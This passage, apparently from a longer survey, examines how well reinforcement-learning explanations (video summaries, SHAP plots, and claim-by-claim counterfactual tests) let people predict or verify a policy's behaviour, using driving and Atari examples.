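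Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested a policy with this kind of weakness. It had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid and usually failed from another. People watched ten clips, then saw the policy in the room where it usually failed and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. One of the two false videos showed a policy that always succeeds.

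Guessing would score 33 per cent. People who saw critical states from the training room scored 15 per cent, and those who saw random clips from it scored 4 per cent. A third group saw clips that started all over the grid, including the test room, and scored 36 per cent. Scores far below chance suggest that people held a false belief, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many assumed a policy that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Anyone who assumed this would choose the successful video, which was always the wrong answer.

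Each group had only ten people, and Frost and colleagues chose a room where optimistic predictions would be wrong. Every group saw clips, so the clips may have failed to correct people's optimism rather than caused it. In a separate task, people predicted whether a policy would succeed when starting from various rooms. They were right 63 to 69 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the kinds of clip.

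More recent studies also ask people to predict what a policy will do, but the explanation covers the state they are asked about. In *ReShap* (2026), people work out the policy's action in an Atari game from a readable version of the policy. In *CausalXRL* (2026), they use a causal model of the current position in a strategy game to choose the policy's likely plan from a list. These tasks can test whether people understand an explanation, but not whether they can predict the policy's behavior in states the explanation doesn't cover.

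### Looking for a fault

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* describes a small study in which people had to find the event that triggered a behaviour. Five people used HIGHLIGHTS clips, and eight used ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users describe a situation and watch matching clips. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users guessed the trigger after two videos, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. But the HIGHLIGHTS users' guesses all came from examples they had seen in an earlier task, while three ASQ-IT users thought of possibilities they had not been shown, such as the car's speed.

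ASQ-IT users could also check their guesses. In an earlier account of the study, *ASQ-IT* (2023), six of the eight recognised the correct trigger as soon as they searched for it. Six people revised their guesses, and four of them improved their answer. Being able to check a guess is an advantage over a fixed set of clips, but users still have to think of the right search, such as searching for ice when they are worried about a car.

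*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had 82 people judge policies' capabilities and limitations from different kinds of summary, which showed common situations, rare ones, or moments when the policy was uncertain. According to Huber and colleagues, such summaries helped people identify regions where a policy needed more training. But a weakness that affects a whole region is much easier to find than a rare fault. None of these studies planted a fault that occurs in, say, one episode in 1,000 and counted how many viewers found it.

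### Confidence about states that nobody showed

It can be reasonable to trust a policy more on ice after watching it drive well on dry roads. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a car handles both, a 30 per cent chance that it handles only dry roads, and a 20 per cent chance that it handles neither. She then sees ten faultless clips, all on dry roads, and rules out that it handles neither. Her estimate of the chance that it handles ice should rise from 50 per cent to 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. Another thousand faultless clips on dry roads should not change that estimate, because a car that handles only dry roads would drive as well in them as a car that handles both. If the clips make her more than 62.5 per cent confident that the car handles ice, she is over-trusting it.

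Critical-state summaries may encourage over-trust. A state with a high criticality score can be easy, like a clear red light, but people may assume the summary shows the hardest moments and conclude that a driver who copes with those will cope with the rest.

In the driving study, people who had seen either policy's critical states were less inclined to take control from it, across the seven critical test states, than people in the other groups. Huang and colleagues present this increased trust as a benefit, and it may be one for the better policy. But the worse policy fails in at least two of the seven states, and a passenger who trusts it there will not take control when she should.

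People's confidence is a poor guide to how accurately they have judged a policy. When Amir and Amir asked people to compare the 400-game and 2,000-game policies, HIGHLIGHTS clips made them more accurate than random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is sufficient because they are unaware of what it leaves out. *Let people fail!* (2024) describes a similar problem in people learning a task with an AI assistant that explains its suggestions. They often followed the suggestions uncritically and did well in training, but were less able to generalise what they had learned. One proposed cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

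A summary can also mislead when every part of it is accurate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out that showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately can misrepresent what the agents do together. For example, two robots might each use the left door 60 per cent of the time but use different doors from each other 80 per cent of the time. A summary of each robot's usual choice would show both going left, which happens only 20 per cent of the time.

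### Rejecting a bad policy

Summaries are more reliable when they give someone a reason to reject a policy. A viewer can reject a driving policy after one clip of the car hitting a pedestrian, without guessing what the policy does in other states. This fits the Pong results, in which people reacted strongly to a wrong action and hardly at all to a gap. Ten clips take a minute or two to watch, so it makes sense to check them for obvious mistakes before running a long series of tests.

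People can also be wrong to reject a policy, as when they mistook the best Pac-Man policy's early risks for incompetence. It is harder to judge a policy that performs very well in training but treats the wrong states as critical. Huang and colleagues do not settle whether people should trust such a policy, but they suspect it will fail in some situations outside its training. If they are right, a summary can help people spot a risk that average performance does not show, and the next step would be to test the policy in those situations.

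## What does a feature-importance summary plot leave out?

Unlike a set of clips, which shows only a few states but in full, a feature-importance plot can draw on thousands of states but shows none of them. It shows only scores for each *feature*, such as the car's speed or its distance from the crossing. Saulières classifies summaries made with SHAP, a popular method of computing these scores, as explanations of a whole policy.

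### Dividing the credit for a decision

SHAP is based on the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group achieves among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has two, and a bill needs a majority. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can. If the parties join a coalition in random order and the one that creates the majority gets the credit, the credit always goes to the second party to join. Each party is equally likely to join second, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

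With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that does not include i, and v(C) is what that group achieves. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

When we explain a policy's choice of action, the features are the players, and v(C) is the probability of that action when only the features in C are available. Suppose a policy brakes in 10 per cent of all states and is certain to brake in the current one. Then v is 0.1 with no features and 1 with all of them, and the features' scores add up to the difference, 0.9.

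A network needs a value for every feature, so the method has to fill in the missing ones. Beechey and colleagues mostly average over the states that share the available values, weighted by how often the policy visits them. SHAP usually takes the missing values from unrelated states. The two approaches can give different results when features are correlated. Suppose a car follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances, but each arrow always appears with the same distance. The averaging rule gives the arrow and the distance equal credit, because either is enough to predict the turn, while SHAP's usual rule gives the distance no credit.

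In large problems, the scores in a plot are normally estimates, because an exact calculation covers every group of features, and 20 features form more than a million groups. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to approximate the scores.

A *summary plot* pools the scores from many states. The simplest version is a bar chart, where each bar's length is the average of a feature's scores after dropping their minus signs. A dot plot has a row for each feature, with a dot in each row for every state. The dot's position shows the score, and its colour shows the feature's value.

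### Actions, returns and predicted returns

A score can explain the policy's action, the return it then receives, or a prediction of that return. Beechey and colleagues use the example of a car that passes two road signs to show how much these three can differ. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The second points left and gives 2 miles. The car receives −1 for each turn and +10 for arriving, so its return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route.

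At that junction, the distance of 10 miles scores +0.25 for the action, because it helps predict that the car will turn right. It scores 0 for the return, because turning left would have been just as good. It scores −0.25 for the predicted return, because a car 10 miles out can expect a return of 8, below the average of 8.5 over the two junctions. All three scores are correct, so a reader can't interpret a plot without knowing which of them it shows.

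Mixing them up can lead to false conclusions. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, a policy plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. The opponent has two marks in a row, and the policy is about to block the third. Every game is a draw, so the predicted return is zero in every state, and every square has a score of zero for the prediction. Someone who took these scores for an explanation of the policy's actions would wrongly conclude that it ignores the board. Explaining the return instead gives the opponent's two marks the highest scores. Beechey and colleagues point to several earlier studies that applied SHAP to a network's value estimates, and warn against reading such scores as explanations of behaviour.

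Even a plot of actions can mislead if it treats the numbers that label actions as quantities. Suppose the program codes braking as 1, holding speed as 2 and accelerating as 3. If the policy brakes in half of the relevant states and accelerates in the other half, the average is 2, the code for holding speed, which the policy never does in those states. Explaining the probability of each action separately avoids this problem.

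### Why the signed scores average to zero

Beechey and colleagues prove in their Proposition 45 that a feature's signed scores average to zero across states, for every policy, feature and action, if each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it. This average therefore can't show whether a feature generally makes braking more likely.

For any group of features C, the value v(C) in a state is the average probability of the action among states with the same values of C. Averaging v(C) over all states gives the policy's overall probability of the action, whichever features are in C. The difference v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) therefore averages to zero for any feature i. The Shapley value of i is a weighted sum of these differences, so it also averages to zero.

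Suppose a policy brakes exactly when someone is in the road, which happens in 10 per cent of states. The pedestrian feature scores 0.9 in those states and −0.1 in the rest, so its average score is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. A feature the policy ignores would have the same average, even though the pedestrian feature determines every action.

The same result holds for predicted returns but not for actual returns. Averages over a different distribution of states can differ from zero. The result also depends on how the method fills in missing values. Under SHAP's usual rule, the proof works if the features are independent. If they are correlated, only the total across all features has to average to zero.

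Bar charts average absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. A long bar then shows that a feature often changes the probability of braking by a large amount, but not whether the feature raises or lowers that probability, or in which states.

### A fault flag

Suppose a driving policy uses two binary features. Feature f is 1 if someone is in the road, which is true half the time. Feature g is 1 if the car's self-test reports a fault, which happens in one state in 1,000, independently of f. The policy brakes when exactly one of them is 1. It therefore brakes for pedestrians and drives on when the road is clear, unless the self-test reports a fault, in which case it brakes on an empty road and drives into pedestrians.

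Consider the state with a pedestrian and no fault. The probability of braking is 0.5 with neither feature available, 0.999 with f alone, 0.5 with g alone and 1 with both. If f comes first, it adds 0.499, and if it comes second, it adds 0.5, so its score is 0.4995. The same calculation for the other states gives:

| Pedestrian (f) | Fault (g) | Share of states | Action | Score of f | Score of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
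| 1 | 0 | 49.95% | brake | 0.4995 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 0 | 49.95% | drive on | −0.4995 | −0.0005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05% | drive on | −0.0005 | −0.4995 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05% | brake | 0.0005 | 0.4995 |

The average absolute scores are about 0.499 for f and 0.001 for g, so on a bar chart 10 centimetres wide, the bar for g would be a fifth of a millimetre long. A reader would conclude that the policy responds to pedestrians and that the fault flag hardly matters, even though the flag reverses every decision when it is on.

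A more precise chart would not help. A cautious policy that brakes whenever there is a pedestrian or a fault has exactly the same average absolute score for g as the dangerous policy, 0.000999, and its score for f is 0.4995 instead of 0.4990. Their bar charts are practically identical, even though the cautious policy does the safest thing in a fault and the other does the most dangerous.

A dot plot shows the sign of each score, so it could reveal the problem if it included the right states. In 500 random states, the chance of no fault is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. In that case, if the software also uses those states to fill in missing values, g never varies and all its scores are exactly zero. The chance of exactly one fault is about 30 per cent. The plot then has a single outlying dot for g, which might show that the fault made braking less likely but not that someone was in the road.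 Only about 5 per cent of samples of this size include both a fault with a pedestrian and a fault without one, which would at least show that the flag can make braking either more or less likely. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fault, the plot needs about 3,000 states.

Choosing the states deliberately works much better. If half of the plotted states have a fault, the scores in the table give bars of 0.25 for both f and g. But someone has to suspect the flag before they can choose states this way.

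### When a short bar supports a claim

Scientists often use average absolute SHAP scores to decide which features they can ignore. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) find in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that even a score of zero in every possible state is not enough to justify ignoring a feature. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring and the function varies with both coordinates, but the first coordinate has a SHAP score of zero everywhere on the ring.

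This can happen because SHAP combines values from different states. If it combines one point's horizontal position with another's vertical position, the result is usually off the ring. The function can have values there that cancel its dependence on the first coordinate. In driving, SHAP might combine a distance of 2 metres with a speed of 20 metres per second, a state that a careful policy would never reach. The network's output for that state then affects the scores of real ones.

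Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores remedies this, because the plotted states then include these unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose there are d features, the policy's output is between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some function that ignores the feature then matches the policy with a mean squared error below d²ε.

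In the fault-flag example, the features are independent, so shuffling doesn't change the distribution. The bound is 4 × 0.000999, or about 0.004. Rounding the function's output to 0 or 1 gives a wrong action only where the error is at least 0.5, which makes the squared error at least 0.25. A policy that ignores the flag could therefore match the original in at least 98.4 per cent of states. This guarantee covers states that nobody plotted, but every fault could fall in the remaining 1.6 per cent. The plot can support a claim about how often the flag matters, but it can't show that the flag never matters.

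The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With 20 features and an average score of 0.001, the bound on the squared error is 0.4, which is worse than the maximum of 0.25 from always guessing 0.5. When the average comes from a sample, the bound includes an extra term for sampling error. The bound also applies to shuffled states, where some feature combinations that matter on real roads may be rare.

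### What the scores show about nearby states

People also use scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, such inferences can be no better than guessing.

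The theorems cover scoring methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores in a state add up to the model's output in that state minus its average output over a set of baseline data. It is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

For example, suppose a policy's only feature is distance, all distances from 0 to 50 metres are equally common in the baseline data, and the policy brakes with probability 0.5 at 15 metres. Completeness makes the score at 15 metres equal to 0.5 minus the average braking probability over all distances. One such policy might brake more as the car approaches, with probability 0.2 at 20 metres and 0.8 at 10 metres, and another might do the opposite. If both average 0.5 over the whole range, both score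 zero at 15 metres, so the score doesn't distinguish them or show that distance affects either one.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the state in question, with some baseline data outside the neighbourhood of interest. And the set of possible models must be rich enough to include any that behave in a given way inside the neighbourhood and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. For any local behaviour and any score, there is then a model that has both. (An action probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can't produce every score, but the distance example shows that the ambiguity remains.)

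Therefore, no test based only on the scores can reliably tell one local behaviour from another. Suppose a test has at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting any policy that brakes less as a pedestrian gets closer. Then for some policies that behave correctly, its false-alarm rate is also at least 90 per cent, or arbitrarily close to it. In the worst case, the test is no better than flagging policies at random 90 per cent of the time.

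This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The networks were not reinforcement learning policies, but policy networks are not obviously easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that even for models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction of change between 25 and 50 per cent of the time under certain conditions.

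The theorems do not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, the scores identify its behaviour correctly. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the state, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, running the model many times on altered inputs can test its sensitivity directly, though the limit does not make SHAP reliable. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

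A dot plot also shows more than the score from one state. If distance is the only feature, the dots for different distances trace the whole curve, up to a constant, and the two policies are easy to tell apart. The same holds for any policy whose output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, but not when features interact, as they do in f and g.

The plot also gives little information about values between the dots unless something limits how sharply the policy can change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be, measured by how well those functions can fit random labels. SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores in a state depend only on the tree's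 overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that state. A deep enough tree can isolate any other points in tiny regions and output anything there. The proof concerns the scores from one state, but the same argument works for 500 states.

If the tree's depth has a known limit, SHAP scores become informative, but only in the sense that they rule out a meaningful part of the possibilities. They don't measure how often the policy fails.

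### Using a plot to decide what to test

SHAP's usual rule gives a score of exactly zero to any feature the policy never uses. A nonzero score, if computed exactly rather than estimated, therefore proves that the policy uses the feature somewhere, though perhaps only for combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. That can be enough to warn of a possible problem. For example, if the plot for a driving policy shows a long bar for the day of the week, an engineer should find out why.

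A feature that seems irrelevant may get a high score for a harmless reason. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP can give importance to a feature that has no statistical link to the target. For example, vibration might distort a car's distance readings. A good policy would use a vibration sensor to correct them, and the sensor would get a high score even though vibration is unrelated to whether anyone is in the road.

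Beechey and colleagues show how to follow up a pattern in the scores. In a small version of Minesweeper, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative scores for the return. The researchers hypothesized that this was because seeing these squares made the policy more likely to open them. They then calculated separate scores for the probability of opening each square, and these supported the hypothesis. They note that the original scores did not guarantee this result.

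They also report that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the scores for a taxi's horizontal and vertical positions, and still wrote an interpretation that they later judged to be not entirely wrong. If experts can find a partly convincing interpretation of mislabelled scores, a convincing interpretation is weak evidence that someone has understood a plot. The fault flag is easy to check directly by running the network on the same state with the flag off and then on, and seeing whether the action changes.

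## How can one test whether a local explanation is accurate?

Running a network with its fault flag off and then on is a good test because the result could support or contradict the explanation. Explanations in words can be tested the same way. If someone says that a car braked because a person was in the road, this implies that it would not have braked on an empty road. Anyone who can run the policy can remove the person from the same state and see whether the car still brakes.

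Some explanations make no testable predictions. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, cite a claim that a game-playing policy noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy and shot at it. They point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. The claim would become testable if it implied, for example, that the policy stops shooting at divers that are a different colour from the enemies.

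### From an explanation to a score

Suppose a car moving at 10 metres per second brakes 15 metres from a crossing. The explanation is: "It braked because someone was in the road and it was going fast. The rain made no difference." To test this, we split it into claims. For each claim, we choose one or more changes to the state and write down the action the claim predicts before we run the policy on the edited states.

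| Claim | Edit | Predicted action | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person mattered | Remove the person | hold speed | hold speed |
| The speed mattered | Reduce speed to 2 metres per second | hold speed | brake |
| The rain did not matter | Stop the rain | brake | brake |
| The rain did not matter | Make the rain heavier | brake | brake |

Three of the four predictions match, so the explanation's fidelity on these edits is 75 per cent. The mismatch shows that the claim about speed is wrong, at least for speeds as low as 2 metres per second. The matches are weaker evidence, because other explanations may predict the same actions. For example, a policy that brakes for any large object would also hold its speed once the person was gone. To distinguish between these explanations, we need an edit for which they predict different actions, such as replacing the person with a large cardboard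 box.

A policy's action can also have two sufficient causes. If the traffic light was also red, the car would still brake with the person removed, even though the person alone would have been enough. The tester then has to remove the person and the red light separately and together.

A score based on a few edits is only rough. For example, with five edits, an explanation whose predictions are right half the time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right.

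### Fidelity and coverage

An explanation can be accurate wherever it applies and still apply almost nowhere. Suppose we record 1,000 states spread evenly over the last 50 metres before a crossing, and someone is in the road in a tenth of the states at every distance. The policy brakes when someone is in the road and the car is within 30 metres, which happens in 60 states. Otherwise it holds its speed. Here are three explanations of this policy:

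| Explanation | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| "It brakes if someone is in the road within 5 metres." | 1% | 100% |
| "It brakes in the last 30 metres and not before." | 100% | 46% |
| "It never brakes." | 100% | 94% |

The last explanation has the best combination of scores but is the most dangerous to believe, because it is wrong in exactly the 60 states where the car brakes for someone. Testing equal numbers of braking and non-braking states would lower its fidelity to 50 per cent.

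Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, defined similar measures for language models that explain their own answers. *Precision* is the share of correct predictions among the inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. *Generality* is the variety of those inputs, measured as one minus their average similarity. It differs from coverage because an explanation can apply to very different states that are all rare. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.05), and precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation.

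They also checked that their test could detect bad explanations. When they made the model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) turned written explanations into rules and compared them with the actions of policies in four environments. When the explanations left out the least common 30 per cent of each group of similar states, the rules covered 96.3 per cent of all states and matched 67.4 per cent of the policies' actions, with the nearest rule used where none applied. When the explanations included every state, the rules covered all states but matched 63.1 per cent of the actions.

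An explanation can also predict most actions correctly and still fail to predict the outcome. In CartPole, where the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the rules matched 73 per cent of actions on average but earned only 17 per cent of the highest reward recorded. The rules' mistakes lead to states that the original policy would have avoided, and the pole soon falls.

### Claims based on saliency maps

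Atrey and colleagues argued early on for testing explanations of reinforcement learning policies by experiment. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the policy's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. They proposed writing each claim in a form an experiment could refute: certain objects are highlighted, so the policy has learned to recognise a certain pattern, which results in a certain behaviour.

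Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims with a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state rather than just the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a popular claim is that policies learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker when the bricks moved one way and stronger when they moved the other, so it depended on where the tunnel was.

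The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies seemed brighter on the map when they were close to the player, but brightness and distance showed no substantial correlation across 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness. The maps also highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the policy's reward by different amounts, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The loss of reward suggests that the policy used the score, but the map did not show which changes would do the most harm.

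The experiments on tunnels and enemies measured changes in the maps, not in the policy's actions. They show that the maps are poor evidence for the claims, but the policy might still aim at tunnels. To find out, one would have to move the tunnel and record where the policy sends the ball. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

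Pong offers a clearer example of a misleading map. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which the game moves up and down with the ball. Their maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as if the policies were keeping track of everything relevant. "It follows the ball" and "it follows the opponent's paddle" predict nearly the same actions in ordinary play, so watching more ordinary games would hardly help to show which is right. Blüml and colleagues' software can freeze the opponent's paddle while the ball is moving towards the policy's paddle, which makes the two explanations predict different actions. Earlier experiments had found that policies play worse when someone hides the opponent or alters its behaviour.

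Poor play in an altered game could have other causes, such as the game becoming harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes that should make games no harder for people, and tested 128 people on altered versions of 15 games. But a network trained without motionless paddles can still play badly when a paddle is frozen, even if people find the change easy. The policy's movements would be better evidence than its score. If it moves to the height of the frozen paddle instead of the ball's, it is probably following the paddle.

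### Checking an explanation claim by claim

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of test into a benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, based on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Kim and colleagues trained three policies with different rewards: one favours finding diamonds, one favours collecting many items, and one loses reward for attacking monsters. Someone who knows the game but not the policy will therefore often guess wrongly what it will do. Each of the 41 scenarios combines a policy, a state and a question, such as "When will the model sleep?"

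To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five tests. Each test has a claim, an edit to the state, and the action the claim predicts. A program then makes each edit and runs the policy. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actions.

Kim and colleagues also use tests of this kind to improve explanations. A language model drafts an explanation with the help of tools such as SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS, divides it into claims, and runs up to three tests on each doubtful one. For example, if the draft claims that the policy made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritizing iron, the language model can remove the iron from the state and see whether the policy still makes the pickaxe. After testing, the language model removes or rewrites claims that failed, and leaves out or qualifies those it could not settle.

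| Explanation | Match with policy's actions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, unchecked draft | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Draft revised after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Draft revised after testing its claims | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The strongest baseline was the raw output, which was also by far the least fluent. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft did not help. When Kim and colleagues scored different versions of the same drafts together, testing the claims raised the score by 0.22 more than reflection did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). The improvement therefore came from running the policy, not from rewriting the text. It is less clear how much of the improvement depended on testing specific claims, because they did not give the language model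 the same number of extra runs without directing them at its claims.

At a score of 0.46, more than half of the predictions were still wrong. Kim and colleagues warn against reading the score as the share of true statements in an explanation. It depends partly on the evaluator, which may misread the explanation, propose an invalid edit or rely on its own assumptions. With a smaller language model as evaluator, the checked explanations scored 0.28, which was still the highest score, ahead of 0.17 for the raw output. However, both evaluators belong to the same family of models. The study had no human participants, so it does not show that a human reader would predict the policy any better.

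The evaluator also derives the tests from each explanation's own claims, so a cautious explanation with a few simple claims might get easier tests than an ambitious one. Kim and colleagues therefore had a language model rate how informative each explanation was. Checked explanations and unchecked drafts both scored 0.90, so checking does not seem to have made them less informative.

Another concern is that the evaluator edits states with the same tool that the language model uses to check its draft. If an explanation includes a checked claim that the policy attacks when its health is full, the evaluator can set health to full and predict an attack. A correct prediction shows that the explanation is accurate about an earlier run, but not that it helps with new states. In a separate experiment on tables of medical, credit and criminal-justice data, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to tests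 copied from the explanation, but in Crafter they only counted each prediction as right or wrong.

### Edited states that could never occur

Altering a state can easily produce one that makes no sense. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) describes a program that generates altered game screens. One of its Seaquest screens had two submarines, although the player controls only one. The policy still chooses an action on such a screen, but the action is hard to interpret.

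Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that training does not teach a network how to handle inputs unlike its training data, so its output for them depends heavily on accidents such as its random initial weights. Two driving policies could agree on every real road but disagree about a car with a negative speed. Hase and colleagues suggest including edited inputs in training, which reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points on six text datasets. However, retraining an existing policy this way produces a new policy, and tests of the new one may not apply to the old one.

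The editing method can change which explanation scores higher. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, hid a game screen and revealed its pixels in the order of importance given by a saliency map. A good map should quickly restore the policy's preference for its original action. For a Pac-Man policy, one saliency method scored 1.70 when black pixels hid the screen, while a random map scored 0.06. When randomly coloured pixels hid the screen, the same saliency method scored −0.74, worse than the random map's −0.22.

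Other edits produce a possible state but change more than the tester intended. Moving a player to a new position to test whether position matters also changes the distance to every enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. If the policy's action changes, the tester doesn't know which difference caused the change.

A small edit to a state can be unrealistic. Moving a chess pawn back one square barely changes the position, but no legal sequence of moves leads from the original position to the edited one. *RACCER* (2023) therefore measures how many actions are needed to get from the original state to the edited one, and how likely the policy is to take them. These measures are useful for claims about normal operation, but a claim that the policy never fails from a set of states may also cover states it is unlikely to reach on its own.

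### Easy questions and knowledgeable evaluators

Even with realistic states, an evaluator may predict the policy's actions without using the explanation. Most people would guess that a car brakes for a pedestrian, so reading an explanation first may contribute nothing to a correct guess.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by asking language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models were right more than 70 per cent of the time without any explanation or example of the classifier's behaviour. The classifiers were wrong in half of the test cases, so always giving the true answer would score only 50 per cent. The language models must therefore have shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Replacing the class names with neutral labels prevented this, but the best-scoring explanations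 were then ones that revealed which label stood for which class.

Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiment with tables of data. A language model with no access to the classifiers wrote explanations that scored 0.74, while checked explanations scored 0.70 (chance is 0.5). The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature, so that general knowledge was a worse guide to its behaviour. The language model's score fell, while checked explanations scored 0.71.

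One remedy is to measure how much the explanation adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have evaluators make each prediction with and without the explanation. If their accuracy is A₁ with it and A₀ without it, the gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises evaluators' accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent has a gain of 0.25, because it removes a quarter of their errors. A negative gain means the explanation misled them. Mayne and colleagues take their test cases from real data, choosing ones that differ from the original in at most two features. Someone testing a policy could choose recorded states in the same way.

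Choosing the test states before reading the explanation also helps. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of such states to their benchmark, which would stop a narrow explanation from getting easier tests. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the model makes mistakes, since these reveal more about that particular model. For a driving policy, the set should include states where the policy does something a sensible driver would not.

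### Would the explanation fit another policy?

Suppose one car brakes when someone is in the road, and another brakes at every crossing. Both will brake at a crossing with someone on it, and the explanation "It braked because someone was in the road" will sound equally convincing for either car. Kim and colleagues give a similar example from Crafter, in which two policies choose the same action in the same state but follow different rules.

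We can detect an explanation that would fit any policy by testing it on both cars' policies. When we remove the person and run each policy, the first car holds its speed, as the explanation predicts, but the second still brakes. An explanation that predicts both policies equally well, even in states where they act differently, contains nothing specific to the policy it is meant to explain.

A *sanity check* applies the same idea to saliency maps by comparing a trained network's maps with those of a damaged copy. Huber and colleagues replaced the weights of Atari policies with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the final layer, which produces the action values. A map that reflects the policy's decisions should change greatly. Most of the methods they tested passed, but maps from Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for reinforcement learning, depended relatively little on the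 final layer. Noise Sensitivity measures how blurring part of the screen affects the values of all actions together. When Huber and colleagues changed it to measure only the effect on the chosen action's value, its maps depended much more on that layer.

Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it shows only that the maps depend on the network. A map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong objects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about language models, that a description can be detailed enough to reconstruct a network's internal state and still be wrong about what that state does. Testing whether a stated reason is the real one still requires running the policy in a state where that reason and a rival one would lead to different actions.

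## How far beyond one state does an accurate explanation hold?

Suppose a car brakes 15 metres from a crossing, and prediction tests confirm that it braked because someone was in the road. The tests cover only that state and a few edited copies of it, so they don't show whether the car would also brake for someone 16 metres away, or 35. Most explanations don't include the range of states in which they hold.

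### A region and a rule

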